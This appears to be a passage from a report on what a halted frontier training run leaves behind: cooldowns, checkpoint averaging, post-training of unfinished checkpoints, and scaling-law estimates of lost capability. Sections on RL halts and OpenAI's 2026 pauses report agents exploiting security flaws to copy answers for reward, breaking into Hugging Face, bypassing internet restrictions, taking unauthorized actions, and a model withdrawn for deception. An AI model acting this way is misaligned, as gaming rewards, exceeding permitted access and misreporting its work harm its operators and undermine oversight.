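The best-controlled evidence comes from Hägele and colleagues. They trained 210-million-parameter models with a cosine schedule and with a constant learning rate followed by a 20% cooldown, trying several peak rates for each. At several training lengths, the best cosine run and the best cooldown run ended at almost the same loss. With a 1-billion-parameter model and 100 billion tokens, the average benchmark score was 46.26 for cosine and 46.23 for the 1 - sqrt cooldown. The scores also matched in a run of 460 billion tokens. An 8-billion-parameter test gave a similar result, but it lasted only 12 billion tokens.

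Where the cooldown beat cosine, part of the advantage may have come from its final learning rate, which was zero, while the cosine runs ended at 10% of the peak. When the researchers let the learning rate of a cosine run decay to zero or nearly zero, its loss improved enough to match the best cooldown, but its benchmark score fell to 45.88.

Grigorev (2026), in *IMU-1*, reports a stranger pattern. He developed a 430-million-parameter model and tested schedules on a 70-million-parameter version, with these results:

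| Schedule | Final training loss |
|---|---|
| Cosine | 3.125 |
| Constant rate, no cooldown | 3.188 |
| 10% cooldown | 3.234 |
| 20% cooldown | 3.125 |
| 30% cooldown | 3.172 |

The 20% cooldown ties with cosine, as expected, but the 10% cooldown does worse than no cooldown. Grigorev attributes this to 10% being too short, which leaves the model undertrained. That could explain why it does worse than 20%, but a cooldown that is too short should still perform somewhere between a full cooldown and none.

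Measurement noise is a more likely cause. Grigorev gives one figure per schedule, with no repeats, and uses training loss instead of loss on held-out text. All five figures are multiples of 1/64, rounded to three decimals. Numbers from 2 to 4 have that spacing in bfloat16, the 16-bit format he trained in, so his software probably recorded the loss at that precision. Rounding alone could distort a difference by up to about 0.016, too little to explain the gap of 0.047. But he also gives two different losses, 3.194 and 3.250, for what looks like the same model trained in the same way. If his figures can vary by 0.056 between identical setups, the penalty for a 10% cooldown is within the noise. The benefit of the 20% cooldown is only 0.063, so this experiment is weak evidence for cooldowns as well.

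Liu and colleagues provide better evidence at larger scale. Before starting their production run, they compared WSD with cosine in a proxy model trained for up to 500,000 steps, about 2 trillion tokens. Long cooldowns beat cosine on loss and on both Japanese and English benchmarks. In the production run, the last pretraining cooldown brought especially large gains in grade-school mathematics and multi-step reasoning. They had no cosine run at production scale, so the production results show that cooldowns help but not that the branches were as good as runs planned for the same length.

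### How long the cooldown has to be

Wen and colleagues found that the exact share of the run spent on the cooldown mattered little, as long as it was near the usual 10% and the cooldown didn't begin just after a loss spike. A halt could come just after a spike, because the developer doesn't choose the moment, but starting the cooldown from a slightly older checkpoint would avoid the problem.

Hägele and colleagues found that the share of steps the cooldown needs depends on the length of the run. For a 124-million-parameter model, the cooldown began to outperform cosine when it took up between 10% and 20% of the steps, and extending it beyond about 20% helped little. In a longer run of 200,000 steps, 5% was nearly enough to match cosine. They concluded that the share can shrink in long runs, provided that the cooldown still has enough steps. This fits the valley calculation, in which settling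 takes a certain number of steps rather than a certain fraction of the run.

Published figures from larger models vary widely. (The shares are arithmetic, and the last two rows come from the reports on K2 and Nemotron 3 Super discussed earlier.)

| Run | Tokens at the end of the cooldown | Cooldown tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues, shortest test | 2.1 trillion | 100 billion | 5% |
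| Tian and colleagues, longest test | 10.1 trillion | 100 billion | 1% |
| Tian and colleagues, with high-quality text | 10.6 trillion | 400 billion | 4% |
| Liu and colleagues, first branch | 2.1 trillion | 210 billion | 10% |
| Liu and colleagues, third branch | 6.3 trillion | 210 billion | 3% |
| Liu and colleagues, end of pretraining | 10.5 trillion | 419 billion | 4% |
| Largest K2 model | 17 trillion | up to 1.9 trillion | up to 11% |
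| Nemotron 3 Super | 25 trillion | 5 trillion | 20% |

Developers chose these lengths, and their models may have needed more or less. The two longest cooldowns coincided with a switch to better or more specialised data, so their length probably reflects both how much of that data the developers wanted to use and how long the noise took to settle. But Liu and colleagues found that longer cooldowns kept improving their proxy model over the whole range they tried, so a short cooldown may produce a somewhat worse model than a longer one would.

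Counting steps gives a rough estimate of how long a frontier run's cooldown needs to be. Hägele and colleagues nearly matched cosine with 10,000 cooldown steps, Tian and colleagues tested 100-billion-token cooldowns, or about 12,000 steps, and Liu and colleagues used 50,000 to 100,000 steps. At NVIDIA's batch size of 25 million tokens, 10,000 steps would take 250 billion tokens and 50,000 would take 1.25 trillion, or 1% and 5% of a 25-trillion-token run. So if the purpose is only to remove noise, 10% looks like a cautious estimate for a long run, and 5% may well be enough. This assumes that the number of steps needed doesn't grow much with model or batch size, which none of these experiments tested.

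### Whether averaging can replace the cooldown

A developer who isn't allowed to train any further can't run even a short cooldown, but can still average saved checkpoints. Experiments conflict on how much worse the result would be than a cooled model. Hägele and colleagues found that averages fell short of cooled models at 33 to 360 million parameters, while Meterez and colleagues found that averages could match them at similar sizes.

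Meterez and colleagues point to the averaging window, which grew with the run in their experiments but had a fixed length in the earlier ones. This is probably part of the explanation. A flat window of 2,500 steps puts half its weight on the last 1,250 steps. The growing average also puts half its weight on the last 1,250 steps at about step 31,000, but by step 200,000 that half is spread over the last 8,000. However, Hägele and colleagues also tried longer windows, by combining shorter ones, and never found an advantage in going beyond 2,500 steps, which counts against this explanation.

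The two groups also compared their averages with different cooldowns. Hägele and colleagues used cooldowns that took 20% of the run and ended at a learning rate of zero. The WSD branches that Meterez and colleagues used took 10% and ended at a tenth of the peak rate, and the earlier experiments suggest that both choices leave the loss higher than it could be. Averaging may also work best at a different peak rate than cooldowns do. Meterez and colleagues chose the rate that gave the averaged model the lowest loss, whereas Hägele and colleagues, in their comparison across model sizes, set the constant rate at half the best cosine rate for both cooldowns and averages. Neither group tested a growing average against a 20% cooldown to zero from the same run, which would be the fairest comparison.

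Experiments with a larger model suggest that whether a halted model needs a finishing phase depends on whether it is judged by loss or by benchmarks. Tian and colleagues started a 100-billion-token cooldown at five points between 2 and 10 trillion tokens. They also averaged four checkpoints from a 100-billion-token stretch of the constant-rate run, and the averaged models' benchmark scores closely followed those of the cooled models. According to Tian and colleagues, Li and colleagues at ByteDance also concluded in 2025 that merging (averaging) checkpoints can match a cooled model.

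In their comparison using high-quality text, Tian and colleagues report a lower language-modelling loss for the cooled model (0.675) than for the averaged one (0.697), even though the averaged model scored higher on benchmarks. They take this as a sign that averaging generalises better. Some of the benchmark advantage may come from selection, because they tried several averaging windows and reported the best checkpoint for each method. Still, the averaged model's higher loss agrees with what Hägele and colleagues found, and the benchmark scores give no sign that it made the model less useful.

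A good cooldown probably still reaches a slightly lower loss than averaging does, but for a developer who kept suitable checkpoints, the difference in benchmark performance seems to be small, at least when the cooldown uses the same kind of text as earlier training. Combining the methods doesn't appear to help. When Tian and colleagues cooled down a model they had already averaged, it was ahead early in the cooldown but ended no better than a model cooled from a single checkpoint. Averaging checkpoints from within a cooldown didn't help in their tests either. It did raise the average benchmark score of Grigorev's model from 0.560 to 0.574, but his learning rate had only fallen to a third of its starting value in the final stage, so there was probably still noise for averaging to remove.

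How a developer weights the checkpoints also matters. To imitate a cooldown in which the updates after the oldest checkpoint count at $w_1 \ge w_2 \ge \dots \ge w_k$, Tian and colleagues show that the checkpoint weights must be

$$c_0 = 1 - w_1, \qquad c_j = w_j - w_{j+1}, \qquad c_k = w_k$$

with the middle formula covering every checkpoint between the oldest and the newest. For five evenly spaced checkpoints and the 1 - sqrt curve, this gives weights of about 35%, 26%, 18%, 14% and 6%, starting with the oldest (arithmetic, taking the curve at the middle of each interval). So the newest checkpoint counts least. In their tests these weights scored 64.06 on average, a plain mean scored 63.95, and an exponential average, which favours recent checkpoints, scored 63.01. Hägele and colleagues also got worse results from an exponential average. Since Meterez and colleagues used only exponential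 averages, their method might improve with a different weighting.

Averaging checkpoints can help even when a developer has saved only a few. Tian and colleagues averaged different numbers of checkpoints from the same stretch of 80 billion tokens. Scores on coding benchmarks were 61.7 for a single checkpoint, 63.6 for two, 63.9 for four and 64.7 for sixteen. Averaging two checkpoints therefore gave nearly two thirds of the benefit of averaging sixteen, which is encouraging for developers who delete most of their old checkpoints.

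Averaging checkpoints may also improve the model from a halted cosine run. When Hägele and colleagues averaged checkpoints during a long cosine run, the averaged model's losses partway through largely matched those of the best shorter cosine runs. The model again had 210 million parameters, but the result suggests that averaging can remove most of the penalty for stopping a cosine run early, without more training. Under any schedule, a developer who has only the final checkpoint can't average and would need a cooldown to remove the noise.

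## The view that a halted run leaves only raw material

Averaging and cooldowns can bring a halted checkpoint close to the best base model for the compute spent, but they can't replace the stages of training that the run never reached. If most of a finished product's value comes from those stages, the learning-rate schedule affects only the quality of the base model they start from.

### What the later stages add

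A halted pretraining run misses the next stage, mid-training. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), this stage typically uses 100 to 500 billion tokens of selected text, with extra science, mathematics and code. It also extends the context, the amount of text the model can handle at once, to between 128,000 and 256,000 tokens. Microsoft AI (2026) reports both steps for its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1, which reached a context of 256,000 tokens after mid-training. An agent working through a large body of code needs a long context, and averaging checkpoints wouldn't provide one. Mid-training is short compared with pretraining, though, since even 500 billion tokens is only 2% of a 25-trillion-token run.

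The measured benefit of mid-training can be modest. Singhal and colleagues fine-tuned a base model and a copy that had first been mid-trained on 100 billion tokens, then tested both on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. The mid-trained copy fixed 63.2% of the bugs in a single attempt and the other model fixed 61.2%, so the base model still became a competent coding agent without mid-training.

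Mid-training may matter more for RL. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* cites a study called OctoThinker, in which one RL recipe greatly improved Alibaba's Qwen models but failed on Meta's Llama. The guide attributes the difference to Qwen's mid-training, which contained a lot of reasoning and had already given the model habits such as correcting its own mistakes. But Qwen and Llama differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't isolate the cause.

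A model also learns to act during RL. Microsoft AI says that earlier training gave its base model broad knowledge but didn't specify how it should behave, solve long tasks or decide how much computation to use on an answer.

There are few public figures for the share of a frontier training budget that goes to RL. Kourabi and Patel (2026), analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis, say that increases in RL compute are producing major capability gains, and claim that OpenAI used one base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), a study of models that play chess, found that the best share of compute for RL tends to grow with the total budget. This is consistent with the analysts' account, but chess results give no basis for estimating the share in a frontier language model.

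If Kourabi and Patel are right about GPT-4o, one base model supported several generations of flagship products. That also weakens the raw-material view, because it means a base model doesn't have to be new to be valuable. A model whose training stopped somewhat early might do nearly as well, at least for a developer who is able and allowed to run RL on it.

### Post-training an unfinished base model

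In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) tested whether RL needs a finished base model. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens with a cosine schedule, saved checkpoints along the way, and ran RL on them until it stopped helping. Their algorithm, GRPO, samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score better than the rest. The reward depended mainly on whether the final answer to a mathematics problem was correct, and they gave the model no worked solutions during RL.

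RL on a checkpoint taken after 4 billion tokens, 8% of the way through pretraining, raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, from about 2% to about 18%. The learning rate was still at about 98% of its peak by then (calculated from the cosine formula), so the checkpoint had not been through anything like a cooldown. From 10 billion tokens onward, RL alone did about as well as the standard sequence of supervised fine-tuning followed by RL.

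However, some runs from the earliest checkpoints, between 4 and 10 billion tokens, failed to improve at all, depending on the random seed. The 18% figure excludes those runs. RL was also less effective on MATH, a set of competition problems. Models that scored higher before RL generally scored higher after it, so RL didn't remove the disadvantage of starting from an early checkpoint.

Bansal and colleagues tried two ways of improving the results on MATH. Quadrupling the number of parameters improved the base model but barely changed how much RL added. Adding 10 billion tokens of text heavy in mathematics and reasoning made the gain from RL much larger. They mixed this text in throughout pretraining instead of saving it for the end. This suggests that a developer worried about a sudden halt could spread some specialised data through the run, so that any checkpoint would be a better starting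 point for RL.

The chess results give less support for starting RL early. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, RL produced little improvement when it started from weakly pretrained checkpoints, and the loss at the end of pretraining predicted how well the model played after RL. The amount of pretraining data was closely associated with how quickly RL improved the model. These findings are compatible with those of Bansal and colleagues, because RL can improve an early checkpoint even when a later one would be a better starting point.

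*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern. Models that saw more hard problems in pretraining were always better after RL, but RL itself added most when that exposure had been limited. In that case, it raised the chance of finding at least one correct answer in 128 attempts by more than 22 percentage points on problems harder than those in pretraining. RL can therefore build on partial competence.

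### When the earlier checkpoint is the better one

An earlier checkpoint sometimes produces a better model after fine-tuning than the final one. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters trained on 3 trillion tokens. The base model kept improving until the end of pretraining. But after fine-tuning to follow instructions, the final checkpoint scored up to 3% lower than the checkpoint from 2.3 trillion tokens on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and about 2% lower on ARC, a set of science questions. The fine-tuned final model was only about as good as one made from the checkpoint at 1.5 trillion tokens, halfway through pretraining.

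Watts and colleagues explain the problem with an approximation. Suppose fine-tuning moves the weights by $\Delta$. The resulting increase in the pretraining loss, which measures how much the model forgets, is roughly

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\Delta\|^2\,\kappa$$

where $\kappa$ is the curvature of the loss in the direction of the move. Where the curvature is high, even a small change to the weights does a lot of damage. Springer and colleagues found that models become more sensitive to such changes as pretraining continues. Beyond some point, the extra damage from fine-tuning outweighs the improvement in the base model.

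The learning rate also affects the curvature of the regions training reaches. In the valley calculation used earlier to explain cooldowns, each step multiplies the distance from the river by $1-\eta h$. If the curvature $h$ exceeds $2/\eta$, the weights move further away with every step. A high learning rate therefore tends to keep training out of sharply curved regions, and lowering the rate allows training to enter them. This argument is for plain gradient descent and applies only loosely to Adam.

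Watts and colleagues ran experiments that fit this account. They trained 60-million-parameter models on 192 billion tokens with cooldowns of different lengths. A 20% cooldown gave the lowest loss for the base model, but a 5% cooldown gave the best balance between learning a new task and forgetting old ones. Since 5% was the shortest they tried, the experiments don't show whether skipping the cooldown would have been better still.

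The OLMo-1B comparison mixes these two effects. The checkpoint at 2.3 trillion tokens was trained on less text than the final one, and its learning rate had fallen less. Springer and colleagues point this out. In a separate experiment, they trained models of 15 to 90 million parameters for different lengths, lowering the learning rate to zero each time. Sensitivity still grew with the amount of pretraining, so the learning rate can't be the whole explanation. The distinction hardly matters for a developer with a halted checkpoint, because stopping early means both less text and, under most schedules, a higher learning rate.

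However, few frontier developers are likely to gain from a halt in this way. OLMo-1B got worse beyond about 2.5 trillion tokens, or roughly 2,500 per parameter. Springer and colleagues saw no such decline in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model at up to 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 per parameter. The threshold may depend on this ratio, though that is only a guess. If it does, the largest K2 model was well below it, at about 700 tokens per active parameter.

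The problem may also be smaller when post-training relies mainly on RL, which Springer and colleagues didn't test. Bansal and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning lowered scores on six benchmarks outside mathematics by 4 to 8 percentage points on average, while RL left them essentially unchanged.

The timing of a halt also matters within post-training. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) describes RL runs on a 30-billion-parameter model that started from supervised fine-tuning checkpoints taken after 1, 8 and 16 passes through the data. The runs that started after 1 and 16 passes eventually collapsed. A halt during supervised fine-tuning could therefore leave a model that follows instructions but is a poor starting point for RL.

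Together, these experiments support the raw-material view's account of what a halted pretraining run lacks, but they don't show that the checkpoint is of little use to someone who can still give it the missing training.

### When the halt comes during RL

A developer whose run stops during RL is in a better position, because the model is already attempting tasks and every checkpoint is a working model. Singhal and colleagues ran a short RL test on their mid-trained model after fine-tuning it. Its score on SWE-bench Verified was 63.2% at the start, then 63.0%, 63.5% and 63.0% after 10, 15 and 20 steps. The team could have stopped at any of these points with no clear loss. Twenty steps were too few to expect a gain, so the test doesn't show how much a longer run would have added.

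The larger concern is that the model may have learned methods the developer didn't intend by the time the run stops, because RL reinforces whatever earns a reward. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes an OpenAI run in which agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their environment when their tools were missing or broken. One agent, tasked with recreating a program, used a security flaw to reach the original, copied the answer and received a positive reward. If a run stops before the developer notices and corrects such a reward, the last checkpoint keeps any habits the reward has reinforced.

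A halt can also affect only part of the RL. After its agents took unauthorised actions, Anthropic paused its pre-release models' higher-risk RL environments (simulated settings in which a model attempts tasks) for several weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Most of its RL had resumed by the time it disclosed the pause. If training had ended during such a pause, the model might have had plenty of practice at some kinds of work but too little at others.

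### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI halted several kinds of work over the following months:

| What OpenAI halted | Timing | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a research prototype involved in the break-in | July | OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted researchers' access |
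| RL on its latest models meant for deployment | Announced August 18 | RL resumed after two weeks |
| Its largest planned RL run | Still on hold on August 18 | The hold ended on August 28 |
| A run in which an agent got around internet restrictions | September 20 | OpenAI decided not to resume training that model |
| Other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | After the September 20 incident | RL and internal use resumed on October 1 |

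OpenAI (2026) gave the details about the prototype in a July 28 update. It disclosed the RL pause and the hold on its largest run in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which Axios covered in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. OpenAI slowed down because of the break-in and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might have critical cyber capabilities. While the large run was on hold, OpenAI continued smaller training runs to study the models' behaviour and test its safeguards. The August 28 date comes from a later OpenAI post, *Path to Astra*.

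Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* quotes OpenAI's account of the September incident. During a search task, the agent's search tool returned unrelated results, so the agent looked for another way to get the answer and found a gap in the network restrictions that let it send questions to an outside chatbot. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. OpenAI said it would not resume training that model, even though the reward signal already penalised what the agent had done. The penalty had evidently not yet removed the behaviour, so training seems to have stopped before the model finished learning to avoid it.

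OpenAI then widened the pause. The Tribune quotes the company as saying that RL training and internal use of its frontier models resumed on October 1, 11 days after the pause began, which is consistent with an incident on September 20. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) also gives this date for training. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments and fixed the flaws they found.

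These pauses show that a frontier developer can interrupt RL at short notice, keep its models and continue within days or weeks. But OpenAI chose when to stop and when to resume, and it still had its staff, data and chips. The announced restrictions targeted RL and models using tools, so ordinary pretraining, which involves no tool use, may well have continued. The pauses are therefore poor evidence about an unplanned, permanent stop in the middle of pretraining.

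The run that OpenAI ended for good is closer to what a stop order might cause, although it was already in RL. Its last checkpoint presumably still worked, since the agent had been carrying out a complicated search shortly before, but OpenAI decided not to train it further. The research prototype is another model that a developer kept but largely took out of use. In both cases, safety seems to have mattered more than whether the checkpoint was technically good enough to use.

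The August restrictions also shifted computing capacity to other models. On August 7, OpenAI moved work on Astra into more secure research environments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, in the RL work it analysed, the computing capacity allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the following week. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the decrease. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total and that the total fell by about 2%. A halt limited to one model can therefore leave most of the developer's computing capacity free for training others.

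GPT-6.1 Astra is a different case because OpenAI cancelled its release rather than interrupting its training. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that the model did not meet OpenAI's safety standards. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, which draws on *Wall Street Journal* reporting, the model was better at completing complex tasks but worse at staying within users' limits and less reliable when explaining what it had done.

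OpenAI plans to investigate the cause while it continues to refine the underlying model, and that work could contribute to later versions of GPT-6. "Underlying model" might mean the base model or a later checkpoint that has gone through some RL. If OpenAI goes back to the base model, it can redo post-training without rerunning pretraining. If it continues from a later checkpoint, it keeps more of the earlier work but has to train out the unwanted behaviour.

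## How much capability is lost by stopping early

The three views disagree first about how good the last checkpoint is as a model, and part of that disagreement is about what to compare it with. Comparing it with the finished model shows how far it falls short of what was expected. To judge whether the compute was wasted, the better comparison is with the best model the developer could have planned for the compute already used. The shortfall is several times larger when the checkpoint is compared with the finished model.

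### Stopping Chinchilla halfway

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a formula to the final losses of their 400-odd models:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$E$ is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The next term is the loss added by having only $N$ parameters, and the last is the loss added by training on only $D$ tokens. The published values are $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$.

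For Chinchilla itself, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the parameter term is 0.083, the data term is 0.163 and the loss is 1.937. (The results in this example are arithmetic from the formula.) If training stops at 0.7 trillion tokens, the parameter term stays the same and the data term grows by a factor of $2^{0.28}$ to 0.198. The loss is then 1.972, or 0.035 higher, so the typical probability assigned to the correct next token is about 3.4% lower. In general, stopping after a fraction $f$ of the planned tokens adds

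$$\Delta L = \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\left(f^{-\beta} - 1\right)$$

With half the compute and the usual 20 tokens per parameter, the developer could instead have planned to train a 49.5-billion-parameter model on 990 billion tokens. Its loss would be 1.964, only 0.008 better than the halted model's. The halted model was trained on less text, but its larger size makes up for most of that. The halted model would cost more to run because it has 41% more parameters.

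These figures assume that a checkpoint is as good as the final model from a completed run of the same length, because Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula to completed runs. Meterez and colleagues came close to this in small models by averaging checkpoints, but raw checkpoints can be much worse. *EvoLM* (2025) compares checkpoints taken at 20 and 40 billion tokens of a 160-billion-token run with models trained from scratch for those lengths. After the same brief fine-tuning, the checkpoints were consistently worse on general benchmarks and on easy competition mathematics. Stopping early without averaging or a cooldown would therefore lose more capability than the formula implies.

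The coefficients also matter. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a published chart and fitted the formula again. They found that the original fitting software had stopped before reaching the best values. The paper had also rounded $\beta$ from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical run. Their own fit is

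$$L = 1.8172 + \frac{482.01}{N^{0.3478}} + \frac{2085.43}{D^{0.3658}}$$

The table shows both fits for Chinchilla stopped at four points. The "planned model" uses the same compute at 20 tokens per parameter.

| Stopped at | Above the finished run, original fit | Above the finished run, new fit | Above the planned model, original fit | Above the planned model, new fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.148 | 0.099 | 0.046 | 0.020 |
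| 25% | 0.077 | 0.050 | 0.020 | 0.006 |
| 50% | 0.035 | 0.022 | 0.008 | 0.001 |
| 90% | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.000 |

The gap to the planned model can also be expressed as wasted compute. Under the original fit, a planned model could match the halfway checkpoint with 17% less compute than the halted run used, but under the new fit the saving is only 3%. Halting at 10% wastes much more (56% under the original fit and 36% under the new one) because the model has seen only two tokens per parameter.

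The new fit seems more trustworthy because, as Besiroglu and colleagues point out, the original coefficients imply a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicts the ratio of 20 that Hoffmann and colleagues used for Chinchilla. If the planned model followed the original fit's optimum, the halfway checkpoint would be 0.015 worse than it, but the finished Chinchilla would itself be 0.007 worse than its own optimum. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) gives a third set of coefficients, for the C4 web text. With these, the halfway checkpoint is 0.021 worse than the finished run and 0.001 worse than the planned model, almost the same as with the new fit.

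A longer run loses less when stopped at the same percentage, because its data term is smaller. For a run of 15.1 trillion tokens, the length of the largest K2 model's pretraining, stopping halfway would add between 0.009 and 0.018 to the loss, and stopping at 90% would add between 0.001 and 0.003. These estimates are rough. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula's predictions get worse as the compute gap grows between the models used to fit it and the model it is applied to. The formula also cannot represent a change of training data partway through.

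### Why loss is not capability

The loss is an average over every token, and most tokens have little to do with whether a model can write a working program. In an extreme case, the whole 0.035 gap could come from 1% of the tokens. The loss on those tokens would be 3.5 higher, so the early checkpoint would give the correct token about a thirtieth of the probability the finished model gives it. Nothing suggests that real gaps are this concentrated, but we can't rule it out from the average alone.

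A model's loss can also fall while its test scores show no progress. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports scores during pretraining on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Early checkpoints scored about 25%, the score expected from guessing, even though perplexity, the exponential of the loss, fell consistently across checkpoints in both English and Italian. Finding out what a halted model can do therefore requires testing the checkpoint itself.

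### Which skills come early and which come late

Models seem to pick up simple skills in much the same order. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested checkpoints from the first trillion training tokens of several open models on 91 small tasks. The models included Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, and Pythia, a 2023 family trained on different data. They learned to copy text first, then to make simple changes to words, find facts in a passage and work out what a pronoun refers to. Logic and general knowledge followed, and arithmetic in several steps was among the last skills to appear. The rank correlation between two models' orders averaged 0.81, where 1 would mean an exact match. It was 0.85 between the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 and the largest Pythia, so the pattern has held across several years of changes in training.

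This agreement depends on how the researchers define learning a task. They counted a task as learned once the model passed a fixed accuracy. When they instead set the threshold at a fraction of each model's own best score, the correlations dropped substantially. They consider the fixed threshold more meaningful because a weak model can reach most of its own best score without being able to do the task.

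*ZGCM-1* (2026), from the Zhongguancun Academy in China, has the most detailed recent scores on standard benchmarks. Its developers tested 54 checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter model over 4.19 trillion tokens of pretraining. The learning rate was constant, so the later gains didn't come from a cooldown. Each score below is an average over five neighbouring checkpoints. The last column, calculated from those averages, gives the share of the total improvement the model had made by 2.5 trillion tokens, or 60% of the run.

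| Benchmark | Start | 1.0 trillion | 2.5 trillion | End | Share of gain by 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 11.5 | 38.6 | 57.1 | 59.1 | 96% |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 26.4 | 48.3 | 56.9 | 59.5 | 92% |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 25.0 | 56.1 | 69.7 | 75.9 | 88% |
| Minerva Math (harder mathematics) | 6.8 | 20.4 | 32.8 | 38.4 | 82% |
| GSM-Symbolic (reworded GSM8K problems) | 1.2 | 25.6 | 49.2 | 64.0 | 76% |
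| HumanEval (short programs) | 13.7 | 28.3 | 36.5 | 43.5 | 76% |

The model gained most of its knowledge and skill at easy mathematics early, but was still improving at code and harder mathematics when the run ended. The training data may explain some of the difference, because after the first trillion tokens the developers increased the share of code and mathematics and added text written to teach reasoning.

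The ability to write instructions for practical tasks also develops unevenly. *How2Everything* (2026) reports scores for checkpoints of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, on a benchmark of how-to procedures. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 4.7 after 10% of its pretraining steps, 7.1 after 20%, 8.8 after 80% and 10.4 at the end. It gained 1.6 points in the last fifth of the run, almost as much as the 1.7 points it gained in the previous three fifths combined. The late gain might be due to a falling learning rate or to noise.

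Noise is a problem when the differences are this small. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found that ARC-Challenge accuracy varied over a range of 1.7 percentage points across the last 30 checkpoints of 1-billion-parameter models, with little training between checkpoints. Small test sets add more noise. The ZGCM developers used only 50 questions each for GSM-Symbolic and Minerva Math, so one question is worth two points, and a model that gets 60% right has a standard error of about seven points. The late gain of 15 points on GSM-Symbolic is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

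A model's score on one benchmark can fall even as the model improves overall. Grigorev's small model improved on most benchmarks between the constant-rate phase and the end of the cooldown, but its score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, dropped from 53% to 46%. After mid-training, it was back at 52%. A single benchmark at a single checkpoint is therefore weak evidence of how much capability is lost by stopping early.

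### Whether a dangerous skill could appear suddenly

Individual skills can develop suddenly even when average scores are steady. Liu, Sun and colleagues cite earlier research in which models acquired particular skills suddenly while the loss fell smoothly. If the ability to carry out a cyberattack from start to finish developed this way, a model stopped at 90% might have almost all of it or almost none, and nobody could tell which from the loss.

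One reply is that some jumps come from how a test is scored. Suppose a task has 20 steps and the model succeeds only if it gets every one right. If its accuracy on each step rises from 80% to 90% to 95%, its success rate rises from 1% to 12% to 36%. The skill has improved steadily, but the score makes it look as if a new one has appeared. Heineman and colleagues found that benchmarks gave more reliable predictions about larger models when scored with a continuous measure such as perplexity instead of accuracy. This supports the general point that the choice of metric matters, although they didn't test dangerous skills.

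The reply is only partly reassuring, because a real attack also fails if one essential step fails. The rise from 1% to 36% therefore matters to the victim even if the underlying progress is smooth. A smoother measure can provide early warning, because accuracy on each step improves before the whole task starts to succeed.

Liu, Sun and colleagues give some reason to expect such warnings. They built 38 of their tasks by chaining simpler ones, such as translating a word and then putting it in capitals. In 54 of 76 cases, the model learned the combined task no earlier than its parts, but in the other 22 it learned the combined task before at least one part. They could also predict a combined task's scores fairly well without testing it, using the scores of other tasks at the same checkpoint and the similarity of the model's internal activity on them. These predictions explained 68% to 84% of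 the variation on average, depending on the model. Because the method relies on scores from the same checkpoint, it doesn't forecast what further training would bring. All the tasks were also far simpler than anything dangerous.

For a stop order, the timing of a jump in capability matters as much as its size. If a skill is going to appear during pretraining and nothing else is known about when, it has a 10% chance of appearing in the last tenth. The chance may be higher for a dangerous skill, since complicated skills tend to come late. But in most cases, stopping at 90% would be too late to prevent a skill that pretraining alone was going to produce.

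### A halt at 90%

A model probably has most of the capability that benchmarks measure by the time pretraining is 90% complete. If ZGCM-1's gains after 2.5 trillion tokens came at an even rate, the last tenth of the run added about 0.8 points on MMLU, 2 on HumanEval and 4 or 5 on GSM-Symbolic, which is 2% to 7% of the total improvement on each. The MMLU gain is smaller than the variation Heineman and colleagues saw between neighbouring checkpoints on ARC-Challenge. The same interpolation for OLMo 2 suggests that the 7-billion-parameter model had about 92% of its final how-to score by this point.

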